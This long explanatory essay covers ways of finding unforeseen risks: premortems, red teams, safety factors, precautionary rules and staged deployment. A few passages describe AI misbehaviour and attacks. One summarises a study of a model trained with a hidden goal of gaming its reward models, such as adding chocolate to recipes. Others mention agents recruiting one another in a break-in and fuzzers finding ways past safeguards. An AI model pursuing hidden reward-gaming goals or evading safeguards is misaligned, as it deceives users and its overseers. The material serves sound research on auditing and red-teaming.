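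Collins explains in *The premortem* that people in a study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it was certain than when they treated it as possible. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the study does not show how many were correct. They also varied certainty separately from whether the event lay in the past or the future, and found that certainty made the difference. A leader could therefore probably get the same effect by saying "this will fail" as by saying "this has failed".

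In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself by asking 178 students to assess a plan for handling an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing either its pros and cons or only its cons. After students had proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. A drop in confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but the experiment did not test whether the students had found the plan's real weaknesses.

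An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff in 2016, which Collins also describes, came closer to testing that. The researchers divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan came from a real case in which the original team had missed some serious dangers. Senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it, and noted which teams had found those dangers. The premortem teams did better both on the scores and at finding the dangers the original team had missed.

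This is the best evidence that a premortem can uncover overlooked dangers, though only about 20 teams took part. The researchers also had to know the missed dangers to score the answers. The torpedo's original designers had missed them, but experienced engineers decades later may have found them much easier to imagine.

There is less evidence on whether premortems improve what people do next. In one field trial, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed exercises, half of which used a premortem. With a premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls, fixated less on a single approach and took no longer. Gandhi's *Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports less favourable results from four studies, in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or estimated how many word puzzles they would solve. Premortems reduced people's overconfidence, but also led them to blame imagined failures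 on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. People who did premortems did no more to improve their results than people who did other exercises.

Gandhi's participants were predicting or planning for themselves, whereas a project team may have more power to change a plan. External causes are also sometimes the right ones. But a team that lists "bad luck" has found nothing it can fix, so whoever runs the session should ask what the team could have done about each cause.

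Holding the whole exercise as a meeting doesn't seem to add much. In an experiment with 43 students, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020, *Premortem*) found that groups and individuals ended up about equally confident in a plan. Coulthart found that working face to face reduced creativity, both in a review of research and in an experiment with 21 students of intelligence analysis. Both results favour collecting people's written answers before they hear one another's.

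### Searching an AI model without a list

Most safety tests of AI models look for a harm chosen in advance. For example, a benchmark, or standard test, for toxic language sends a model a fixed set of prompts and counts the toxic replies. In *open-ended red-teaming*, testers use the model, preferably with the tools that real users will have, and follow up anything odd. Reviewers then group the odd behaviour without using a fixed set of labels, and decide which groups matter. Finally, the developer writes a repeatable test for each new problem, because a single example doesn't show how often it occurs.

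*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an early large-scale exercise that collected 38,961 attacks on language models. The attackers were paid members of the public who chose their own topics. Grouping the transcripts afterwards revealed familiar harms, such as offensive language, and subtler ones, such as help with unethical but non-violent acts. However, reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, which is a particular problem when there is no list of what counts as a failure.

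Researchers have built few benchmarks for finding unexpected risks. A survey first released in January 2026, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues' *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, classified 210 safety benchmarks by whether people were aware of the risk and whether they understood it:

| Type of risk | What the benchmarks do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Measure documented failures, often with fixed prompts | 170 |
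| Known unknowns | Search for new forms of anticipated risks | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Test for problems understood in other fields but overlooked in AI safety | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Explore for behaviour that nobody foresaw | 2 |

The researchers searched the papers of leading AI conferences and a preprint library for safety-related terms together with the word "benchmark". Two of them coded ten items independently, compared their answers and revised the coding rules with the rest of the team. The five authors then divided the benchmarks among themselves, and a second author checked each one. After 160 benchmarks, they found no new patterns in new batches, so they coded 50 more to confirm this and then stopped.

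That stopping rule works well for finding the different kinds of benchmark but less well for estimating how common each kind is. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends. Their search terms would also have missed red-team exercises whose organisers did not call them benchmarks.

Some of the classifications are debatable too. For one of the two benchmarks in the last row, Ethan Perez and colleagues used a language model to write large numbers of test questions. The benchmark revealed behaviour that nobody had measured before, but the team chose which behaviours to test, and AI safety researchers had worried about some of them for years. Another coder could reasonably have classified these as known unknowns. The other benchmark, LLMArena, has several models play games together and can reveal behaviour that appears only when they interact.

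Four in five benchmarks measure risks that researchers had already documented, so moving a few between rows would not change the overall result. 68% test single exchanges with one model, so they could not have detected agents recruiting one another through a message board, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. The number in the last row is low partly by definition, because a new danger is no longer unknown once someone has found it and written a test for it. A benchmark therefore usually records what an open-ended search has already found.

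Some methods fall between testing for known dangers and searching for unknown ones. A fuzzer for language models automatically rewrites prompts to find new ways past a model's safeguards, but people decide beforehand which harmful answers to look for. Yu and colleagues also recommend grouping a model's outputs by shared features. In one study they cite, prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" included both practical planning and fictional role-play, which carry very different risks. They suggest inviting outsiders to submit new attacks and adding the confirmed ones to later versions of a benchmark. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now asks developers for some open-ended testing, though outside raters have given most developers low marks for their efforts to find unknown risks.

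### Objections to red teams

Critics object that red teams share their employer's assumptions. The officers in Israel's unit had made their careers in the same army as the analysts they criticised. An AI developer that uses its own models to search for flaws has a similar problem, since the searching model may overlook the same flaws as the model it is testing.

Bringing in outsiders helps, especially people from fields where the danger is already familiar. The five benchmarks for "unknown knowns" are examples of what they can add. One applies what engineers know about *distribution shift*, the loss of performance when a system is given data unlike its training data. But outsiders also miss things that insiders know. In one of Klein's premortems, for a military planning project, a previously silent team member raised a problem that an outside expert probably would not have discovered in a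 meeting: the software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster method, which they had been reluctant to mention.

Red-teaming can also become a ritual. The political scientist Richard Betts warned in 1978 that decision-makers would learn to tolerate an official devil's advocate but disregard the objections, because dissenting was the advocate's job. Nemeth's results make this more plausible, since her participants responded less well to assigned dissent even the first time they heard it. An institution can reduce the problem by choosing people who really disagree and changing them regularly. It can also require a demonstration wherever one is possible. Bank managers who have got used to hearing that their systems are vulnerable will find it harder to ignore a tester who has taken control of one.

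Even demonstrations do not always persuade leaders. In 2002 the US military spent about $250 million on a war game called Millennium Challenge. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, used missiles and small boats to sink 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what the enemy could do, and Van Riper gave up his command. The organisers had some reason to restart, because they had other things to test and the troops were available only for a limited time. But the restrictions made it harder to learn from the defeat. OpenAI's staff likewise saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but testing continued.

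Requiring someone to answer a red team's findings makes the red team harder to ignore, but it is not enough if that person is also under pressure to proceed, as NASA's booster manager was before Challenger. The EU's rules reduce this danger by requiring the firm to send its repair plan to a regulator, which has no stake in the firm's deadlines.

How much a leader should be reassured by a search that finds nothing depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a serious flaw that nobody has noticed. If the red team would find such a flaw nine times in ten, a clean report should reduce that chance to about 4%. If it would find the flaw only one time in ten, the chance should fall only to about 28%. A leader who doesn't know how likely the red team is to find the flaw may feel reassured by a report that is weak evidence.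 Yu and colleagues similarly warn that good benchmark results can create a false sense of security.

Developers can estimate a red team's success rate by planting flaws, as with the automated tests discussed earlier. The estimate will probably be too high for dangers nobody could have thought to plant. Leaders are safer using red teams to find reasons for delay or repair, and giving little weight to a clean report unless the team has a good record on similar problems.

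A search may also produce more problems than anyone can deal with. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (2023), ten teams with 68 members in total produced an average of 17.8 different reasons why their games might fail and 16.7 ways to reduce the risks. A small project might manage that many, but the leaders of a large one would have to rank the results and could again dismiss the important danger as unlikely.

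### When red teams are worth having

The evidence for premortems is strongest where somebody on the team already knows about a problem but has not mentioned it or has not seen why it matters. They are therefore better suited to underappreciated risks than to unknown ones. A premortem takes about an hour, so a modest chance of finding such a problem makes one worth running if the team can still change its plan.

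Finding a danger that nobody knows about usually requires people to experiment on the system itself, and how much they find depends on their access to it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of giving answers that it predicted would score well with the automated systems that rate models during training, even if users didn't want those answers. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that these systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

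Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden goal. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. With only four teams and one planted goal, the difference could partly reflect the teams' skill, and the goal was one that researchers had been able to invent. But many outside evaluators of commercial models have about the same access as the fourth team, so a clean report from them should carry less weight than one from people who can examine the model's training.

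## How strict should a limit be when there is no record to set it from?

A leader may have to set a limit for something too new to have accident statistics or a useful test record. Engineers and toxicologists often face this problem. They take a load or dose they can measure and apply a default multiplier as a margin, without first estimating how likely a surprise is.

### Safety factors in engineering

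A *safety factor* is the load a structure can bear divided by the largest load its designers expect. With a factor of 2, engineers who expect a bridge to carry at most 100 tonnes design it to hold 200. People have probably always built in some spare strength, but *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) dates numerical factors to the second half of the nineteenth century. In the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

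Hansson lists five things that safety factors are meant to cover: heavier loads than the designers foresaw, weaker materials, a faulty theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can partly describe the first two with probabilities, but two probability curves may fit the same strength tests equally well and still give very different rates of exceptionally weak pieces. The other three are mistakes or gaps in the engineers' own knowledge, and Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. The formula of Ord and colleagues makes this correction in principle, but it requires probabilities that nobody knows.

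Spare strength works without those probabilities. Suppose the heaviest load on the bridge turns out to be 130 tonnes, the steel is 15% weaker than specified, and an error in the theory takes away another 20% of the strength. The bridge can then hold 200 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 136 tonnes, so it stands even if its designers foresaw none of these problems.

In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that engineers need both methods. Probabilistic risk assessment helps engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, but in most applications it cannot give an objective probability of failure. Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability.

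*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* takes the opposite view, that no single value of the factor has any engineering significance because loads and strengths both vary, and that the probability of failure should replace it. A factor indeed does not show how safe a structure is, since a factor of 2 on well-tested steel may be safer than a factor of 3 on unpredictable soil. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR (2020) describes the factors used to calculate how cracks grow in aircraft as "quite arbitrary, although historically successful", and notes that the reliability they produce is unknown.

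Spare strength also helps only against failures that more strength would prevent, so a higher factor on a beam's strength will not help if the builders leave the beam out. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing about European building codes, argue that gross errors in design or construction are the greatest danger to the public, and that adjusting the factors mainly affects cost and serviceability.

Engineers guard against other kinds of failure by adding independent barriers. The Titanic's designers thought it unsinkable because four of its sixteen compartments could flood without danger, and it carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for a ship that really is unsinkable, and an analyst who calculates that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life saved. Hansson would still fit them, because the calculation may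 be wrong. The argument is persuasive for lifeboats, which are a small part of the cost of a ship, but it gives no way to work out how much is too much to spend on a barrier.

### Toxicology's tenfold factors

Toxicologists cannot ethically poison people to find a safe dose, so they start from animal experiments. In 1954 Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed taking the highest dose that had no observed effect on animals and dividing it by 100. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility* are considered in chemical risk assessment explains the 100 as two factors of ten. People may be up to ten times as sensitive as the animals, and susceptible people up to ten times as sensitive as the average person. Assessors can add further factors when data are missing:

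safe daily dose = no-effect dose ÷ (10 × 10 × any extra factors)

Suppose rats show no effects after 90 days on 30 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight a day. An assessor first divides this dose by 100, which gives 0.3 mg. The study covered only part of a rat's life, so the assessor divides by 2, which gives 0.15 mg. Nobody has tested the chemical on pregnant animals, so the assessor divides by a further 3, which brings the total factor to 600 and the limit to 0.05 mg per kilogram a day. A 70 kg adult could then take in 3.5 mg a day, and a 12 kg toddler 0.6 mg.

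Data on a chemical can replace part of the default safety factor. *Derivation of a no‐significant‐risk‐level for tetrabromobisphenol A* starts from a dose of 25.6 mg per kilogram a day, which is already adjusted for differences in how animals and people process the chemical. The animal-to-human factor therefore falls from 10 to about 3. Other factors bring the total back up to 100, which gives a limit of about 0.26 mg per kilogram a day.

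The factor of 100 began as a convention. In *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) report that an expert committee of two United Nations agencies called it arbitrary in 1957. The committee also meant it to cover errors in estimating how much people eat and the possibility that additives are more harmful together. By the early 1980s toxicologists had reinterpreted the 100 as two factors of ten, which left no allowance for mixtures. When the toxicologist Renwick later split each ten into smaller parts, he chose values that multiplied back to 100 so that nobody would have to reassess every known toxic substance.

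Later data only partly support the tenfold factor for animals. Small animals generally tolerate more of a chemical per kilogram of body weight than people do, about 4 times as much for rats and 7 times as much for mice. Dividing ten by these figures leaves a factor of 2.5 to cover every other difference between rats and people, and only 1.4 for mice. Martin and colleagues cite a comparison of 61 cancer drugs. For 37% of them, the dose that killed a tenth of the mice was more than ten times the highest dose patients could tolerate. The figure was 19% for rats and 3% for dogs. Cancer patients are often very ill and receive these drugs by injection, so the comparison may be a poor guide to chemicals in food.

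The tenfold factor for differences between people appears to work better for healthy adults. One estimate is that it covers all but 162 in a million. Newborn babies are less well protected because they clear many chemicals slowly. The tenfold factor includes a factor of about 3.2 for differences in how people's bodies process a chemical. In a study of 44 drugs, 26% of full-term babies in their first week, and 70% of premature ones, took more than 3.2 times as long as the average adult to clear half the dose. None took that long after the age of two months.

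Analysts who combined such data found that the full factor of 100 would be too small for from under 5% to nearly 40% of chemicals, depending largely on the distributions they assumed. Martin and colleagues calculate 15 to 20% for limits based on rats, using the analysis they consider soundest. These chemicals will not necessarily all harm people, since many people take in far less than the limit. But up to a quarter of the animals can be affected at the "no-effect" dose without the study detecting it. A small study is less likely to detect an effect, so poor testing can produce a higher no-effect dose and a laxer limit. The *benchmark dose* method avoids this by using the lower confidence bound of the dose that causes a chosen small effect, so weaker data lead to a stricter limit.

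The default factor of 100 persists partly because it would be hard to replace. When the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) updated its default factors in October 2026, *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) kept the 100. It recommended that an international group re-examine the basis for the number, since so many countries use it that any change would need international agreement. An earlier EFSA assessment, *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, kept the 100 because its working group had no evidence for a different value.

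The factor of 2 for short studies has much better support. Bennekou and colleagues cite an analysis of 289 pesticide evaluations in which the no-effect dose for rats was typically 2.5 times as high in 90-day studies as in lifetime ones. Much of the difference arose because rats eat less relative to their weight as they grow, so the same feed gives them a smaller dose. A later analysis of 2,200 rat studies found that no-effect doses were similar whether a study lasted two weeks or two years. But in the first analysis, the ratio exceeded 5 for a quarter of the pesticides tested on rats, so a factor of 2 is closer to a typical correction than a cautious one.

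The extra factor for missing data is the closest toxicologists come to an allowance for unrecognised risk, and it has the weakest basis. EFSA gives no default and leaves the choice to expert judgement. The European Chemicals Agency recommends a factor of up to 10 where tests may have missed effects on children. The toxicology organisation TERA (2005) describes how to check such factors by comparing the no-effect doses from five kinds of study. Like a reference class of past projects, this comparison can show how much a missing study of a familiar kind would typically have lowered the limit, but not what a kind of study not yet invented would have found. Toxicologists also cannot predict harm to a developing foetus from tests on adult animals, as Martin and colleagues point out, so dividing the adult dose may not help.

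*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains how assessors could base a default on data. They would choose a factor large enough for a given share of past chemicals, then enlarge it to allow for uncertainty about how well those chemicals represent the rest, much as Shlyakhter widened physicists' error bars. That would be better than a round number, though a round number has the practical advantage that the people who want a project approved do not get to choose it. Edinburgh's tram planners removed their uplift by arguing that their project was different.

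### Acting before there is proof

A default multiplier needs a measured dose or load to start from. When regulators only suspect harm, they may turn to the *precautionary principle*, which has weak and strong versions. They use it to justify precautionary limits, restrictions they impose before anyone has demonstrated harm.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is a weak version of the precautionary principle. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A government could still decide not to act for another reason, such as cost.

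The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts this with a stronger statement drawn up at Wingspread, in the United States, in 1998. That statement holds that people *should* take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that strong versions also need not be limited to serious or irreversible threats.

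The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) lies between the two. It treats safety factors as part of the scientific assessment, and precaution as a political decision for when the science cannot determine the size of the risk. Any measure should be proportionate to the level of protection that society has chosen, consistent with measures already taken in similar areas, and based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. A total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but funding research or warning the public may be enough. Measures are provisional, but they expire when the science improves rather than on a fixed date.

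The European Commission requires regulators to identify a potentially dangerous effect before they use the precautionary principle. The principle can therefore deal with underappreciated risks, but not with unknown ones. The main exception is prior approval, which the EU requires for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Regulators treat these products as dangerous until the manufacturer shows otherwise, without having to name a harm first. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers have to demonstrate the danger. But even prior approval relies on a list of required tests, so regulators can approve a product with a danger that none of the tests would detect.

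Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator that approves a new drug quickly may expose patients to unknown side effects, but delaying approval may leave other patients to die of the disease. If a possible harm is enough to rule out an option, the regulator can do neither. In Sunstein's view, people still find the principle useful because they notice only some of the risks.

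*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the principle as a rule about who has to do the research. If a product stays off the market until its manufacturer provides evidence of safety, the manufacturer has a reason to look for dangers. This is a benefit because the manufacturer usually knows the product best. But it doesn't answer Sunstein's point that people may be harmed while they wait.

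The philosopher Daniel Steel answers that point in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a usable version of the principle has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportionate, which Steel takes to mean two things. *Consistency* means that the same version, applied to the precaution itself, must not forbid it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. Suppose the rule is to prevent any catastrophe for which scientists have a credible mechanism. It would support a gradual cut in greenhouse gas emissions if climate change could be catastrophic and there were no credible mechanism by which the cut could cause a catastrophe. It would exclude a sudden cut if that might cause a catastrophe of its own.

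This answers the charge of paralysis for identified dangers, but leaves the regulator with an awkward choice for unknown ones. If the rule covers harms that are merely conceivable, the precaution itself will fail the test, because it has conceivable harms too. If the rule requires a credible mechanism, it works, but excludes dangers nobody has thought of. A regulator could instead treat general features of an activity, such as its novelty or how widely it would spread, as evidence that an unknown danger is more likely or would do more damage.

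### The argument from ruin

Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues used features of this kind in their 2014 paper *The Precautionary Principle*. They restricted the principle to *ruin*, harm so widespread and permanent that there is no recovery. A gambler who loses everything cannot win it back, so averaging wins and losses is misleading when one loss could end the game. A small risk also becomes a large one if people take it often enough. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin each year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and for 5,000 years it is under 1%.

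Taleb and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on anyone whose activity could do systemic damage worldwide. They argued for severe limits on genetically modified crops, because crops and their genes spread. They did not apply the principle to nuclear power, because they judged the damage from a reactor accident to be more limited and better understood. Defenders of genetic modification object that plant breeders have also spread new combinations of genes around the world. Taleb and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that traditional selection works gradually, so farmers could weed out failures while they were still local.

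Ruin is certain in the long run only if the risk does not fall fast enough. If the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and falls by 2% a year, the total chance of ruin over all future years is only about 5%. The Shuttle's risk fell at nearly that rate per flight because engineers repaired what had failed. Nobody would be left to make repairs after ruin, so the risk would have to fall because people learned from near misses or smaller accidents.

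Sunstein's objection applies here too, because giving up a technology could also lead to ruin. A society might need new crops to survive a plant disease, for instance. The argument from ruin is most convincing when one option exposes everyone at once and the alternative keeps the exposure local. It helps less when both options have a small chance of ending in catastrophe, and a regulator then has to compare them.

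### Four decision rules on one table

Suppose a regulator has to choose between setting no limit on a new chemical coating, setting a strict limit and banning it. The table shows each option's net benefit to society, in millions of pounds, under three scenarios, with the regulator's estimate of how likely each scenario is.

| | Harmless (90%) | Mildly toxic (9%) | Severely toxic (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
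| No limit | 100 | 20 | −1,000 |
| Strict limit | 70 | 50 | −80 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Expected value.** The regulator multiplies each result by its probability and adds them up. Setting no limit is worth 90 + 1.8 − 10 = £81.8 million, the strict limit is worth £66.7 million and the ban is worth nothing, so the regulator sets no limit. But if the real probability of severe toxicity were above about 2.6%, instead of the assumed 1%, the strict limit would be better. An error of that size would not be unusual compared with NASA's multipliers, several of which were 3 or more.

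Under **maximin**, the regulator compares the worst result of each option and picks the least bad, which is the ban. Because maximin ignores probabilities, the regulator would ban the coating even if the chance of severe toxicity were one in a billion. This makes the rule hard to defend unless the worst case is intolerable or the regulator has no idea of the odds.

**Minimax regret.** Regret is the difference between a result and the best result available in that scenario. The largest regret is £1,000 million with no limit, £80 million with the strict limit (if the coating is severely toxic) and £100 million with the ban (if it is harmless). The regulator chooses the strict limit because its largest regret is the smallest. A weakness of this rule is that adding a poor option can change the choice between the others. Suppose the regulator could also ban the coating and buy new filters for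 the water supply, with results of −100, −50 and 40. The rule would reject this option because its largest regret is £200 million. But the option raises the best result for severe toxicity from 0 to 40, which increases the strict limit's largest regret to £120 million, so the regulator now chooses the ban without filters.

The regulator can seek **acceptable results in many scenarios** by setting a minimum and choosing the option that meets it in the most scenarios. If the minimum is a benefit of £40 million, the strict limit meets it in two scenarios, no limit in one and the ban in none. If the minimum is to avoid a loss, the ban meets it in all three. Analysts may run each option through thousands of simulated scenarios to find the conditions in which it fails. This can expose a weakness that an average would hide, but the result depends on the minimum and the scenarios chosen.

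The strict limit does well under several of these rules, and it has the best expected value if severe toxicity is moderately more likely than estimated. That is a reasonable case for it when a regulator distrusts the probabilities. But all four rules use only the scenarios in the table, and the regulator has reason to think that a scenario is missing.

### Adding a column for everything else

Standard decision theory assumes that people can list every possibility. Economists call the failure of this assumption *unawareness*. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø first studied people who discover a possibility they had not considered. In a 2013 paper they proposed that such people should give it some probability without changing the relative odds of the old possibilities, a rule called *reverse Bayesianism*. If the regulator gives 5% to something new, the other three scenarios share the remaining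 95% in the same ratio as before, 90 to 9 to 1.

In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø turned to people who have not yet discovered anything but expect that they might. Their model adds the possibility of an outcome that the person cannot describe, with a probability and a value of its own. In simplified form,

value of an option = (1 − c) × value over the listed scenarios + c × value of the unlisted outcome

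Here c is the probability of meeting something unlisted. Someone who dreads the unknown gives its outcome a low value, while someone who finds it exciting gives it a high one. Karni and Vierø showed that either person's choices can be consistent, but their theory provides no way to tell which values are correct.

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson consider what a reasonable person should believe about unlisted possibilities. They discuss a *catch-all*, a single entry meaning "something I have not thought of". People cannot describe what it contains, but they can have reasons to think it more or less likely, such as how often similar situations have surprised them.

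Steele and Stefánsson also reject reverse Bayesianism as a general rule, because a new possibility can undermine the evidence for the old ones. Suppose the regulator thinks the coating is probably harmless because fish are thriving in a river that contains it. A biologist then suggests something the regulator had not considered, that these fish may be unusually resistant to this type of chemical. The regulator should now consider severe toxicity more likely relative to harmlessness, instead of keeping the old ratio of their probabilities.

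The regulator can use the catch-all to account for its doubts without naming the danger. Suppose it sets c at 5%. The listed scenarios then contribute £77.7 million to the value of setting no limit and £63.4 million to the value of the strict limit. The strict limit becomes the better choice if the unlisted outcome would, on average, be at least £287 million worse without a limit than with one. The regulator still has to guess whether the difference is that large, but this is a narrower question, and it can consider how many people each option would expose and how quickly it could withdraw the coating.

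The other rules work less well with a catch-all. Under maximin, the regulator would have to find the worst unlisted outcome for each option. Even a ban might lead to something terrible, perhaps because manufacturers switched to a worse chemical. If every option could end equally badly, the regulator can't use maximin to choose between them and faces Sunstein's paralysis again.

### Might unknown benefits cancel unknown harms?

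The regulator has so far treated the unlisted outcome as probably bad, but it could also be good. The coating might turn out to prevent infections, for example. If unknown benefits are as likely and as large as unknown harms, they cancel out on average, and the regulator should ignore the catch-all and consider only the listed scenarios. Ord and colleagues reasoned the same way about dropping a pencil.

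One reply is that harm is often harder to undo. Suppose that, without a limit, the surprise is equally likely to be a gain or a loss of £1,000 million, so it averages zero. The strict limit would cut the loss to £100 million because less of the coating would be in use. If the surprise is good, the regulator can lift the limit once people notice, and society still gains £800 million. Under the strict limit, the surprise is therefore worth £350 million on average. If the chance of a surprise is 5%, this raises the strict limit's total to £80.9 million, above the £77.7 million without a limit, even though a gain and a loss are equally likely.

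This reply holds only if the benefit shows up while use is restricted and the delay is tolerable. If there is only an even chance that the benefit shows up in that time, and society otherwise gains £100 million, the strict limit's total falls to £72.1 million and setting no limit is better again. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, as when a patient dies while a regulator studies a drug. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to compare what each option would make permanent. It favours caution only when the harm from going ahead would last and the benefit would still be available later.

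Another reply is that past surprises have been bad more often than good. Rockets, reactors and construction projects mostly turned out more dangerous or more expensive than officially estimated. If about two in three large surprises were harmful, that alone would justify the strict limit in the example, assuming the limit cut both gains and losses to a tenth of their size.

But those records cannot establish the proportion, because nobody counts unexpected benefits the way accident statistics count accidents. A reactor programme may have cut deaths from air pollution by more than anyone predicted, and its safety record would not show it. The existing evidence on benefits gives little support to the idea that unexpected benefits offset unexpected harms. In a 2005 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that planners had overestimated passenger numbers for nine in ten rail projects. This pattern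 is likely in general because people tend to go ahead with the projects that look best on paper, which makes them more likely to pick those whose risks they have underestimated and whose benefits they have exaggerated.

There is also a physical reason to expect more bad surprises than good ones in some systems. A rocket or a human body works only if many parts interact in particular ways, so most unplanned changes make it work worse. This applies much less to the wider social effects of an invention, which may be good or bad for reasons that have little to do with its design.

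The objection is therefore strongest for remote effects that there is no reason to expect to be either good or bad, and for decisions where delay would cause deaths. It is much weaker when a complicated system is about to expose many people at once, its harms would be permanent, and its benefits would still be available in a few years. A regulator in that situation has good reason to set a tighter limit than the identified risks alone would justify, but the size of the extra margin is still a judgement, because no one has measured how often unrecognised effects turn out to be beneficial.

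## When is it better to start small or to wait?

One reason for a regulator to set a strict limit is that it can be relaxed later, whereas permanent harm can't be undone. The same reasoning can justify delaying a risky step or taking it on a small scale first. Two papers published in 1974 developed this reasoning for projects such as building on wild land: *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, by Claude Henry. Both showed that a planner who compares only average payoffs will build too often. Waiting lets the planner use whatever people learn about the land in the meantime, which is no longer possible once it has been built on. Economists call the value of keeping that freedom *option value*.

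### What a year's wait is worth

Suppose a company has developed a soil additive that would bring £20 million of benefits a year for five years, until something better replaces it. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that the additive will do serious damage of a kind nobody has predicted. The additive stays in the soil, so the damage would come to £300 million whether farmers started using it this year or next. Releasing it to everyone now has an expected value of

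0.9 × £100m − 0.1 × £300m = £60m

If the company waits a year, and any danger is sure to come to light in that time, it will release the additive only if it is safe. It gives up a year of benefits and avoids the damage:

0.9 × £80m = £72m

Waiting is therefore better, even though releasing the additive now would be a good bet. But if the company learns nothing during the year, it faces the same gamble with one year of benefits fewer:

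0.9 × £80m − 0.1 × £300m = £42m

The option value is £30 million, the difference between £72 million and £42 million. Without new information, it is zero and waiting costs the company £18 million.

Most waits fall between these two cases. If a year would reveal the danger with probability d, waiting saves an average of £30 million × d and costs £18 million, so it is worthwhile only if d is above 60%. A leader who cannot say how waiting would reveal a danger has little reason to think that d is that high.

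The company could also sell the additive to a tenth of farms for the first year. This is *staged deployment*, which means giving more users access in steps, with a check before each one. The table shows the expected value of each choice, in millions of pounds, for three different probabilities that the danger becomes apparent in the first year.

| | Never shows | Even chance | Always shows |
|---|---|---|---|
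| Release to everyone now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 42 | 57 | 72 |
| Release to a tenth of farms, then decide | 43.8 | 57.3 | 70.8 |

Starting small is worth about as much as waiting if both are equally likely to reveal the danger. But people often learn more from real use than from another year in the laboratory. If laboratory work had only an even chance of revealing the danger, and a year on real farms was certain to reveal it, waiting would be worth £57 million and starting small £70.8 million. The advantage disappears if the small release cannot be contained. If an engineered microbe spread from the first farms to all the others, there would be no later decision to make about expanding its use.

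### One volunteer at a time

Researchers who give a new drug to people for the first time have to decide how many should take it at once. In March 2006, staff at a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412. The German company TeGenero hoped it would treat autoimmune diseases and some cancers by activating T cells, a type of immune cell. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as large (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). Within minutes of the infusions, the volunteers' T cells released large amounts of the signalling molecules that cause inflammation. All six men survived, but all had multiorgan failure (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*), and some of the consequences were long-term (Royal Statistical Society, 2007).

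The safety margin of 500 was five times the factor toxicologists usually use, but it was not enough. A pause between volunteers would have protected them better. Staff infused all six volunteers within a short time, and the first was already showing symptoms when they infused the last. The reaction took only minutes to appear, so waiting a few hours after the first infusion would probably have limited the injuries to one person.

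The danger was known but underappreciated, since TeGenero's briefing document for the trial mentioned the possibility of such a reaction, and other antibodies had caused it in a few patients. But the pause would have worked just as well against a danger nobody had thought of, because the staff would only have had to notice that the first volunteer was ill.

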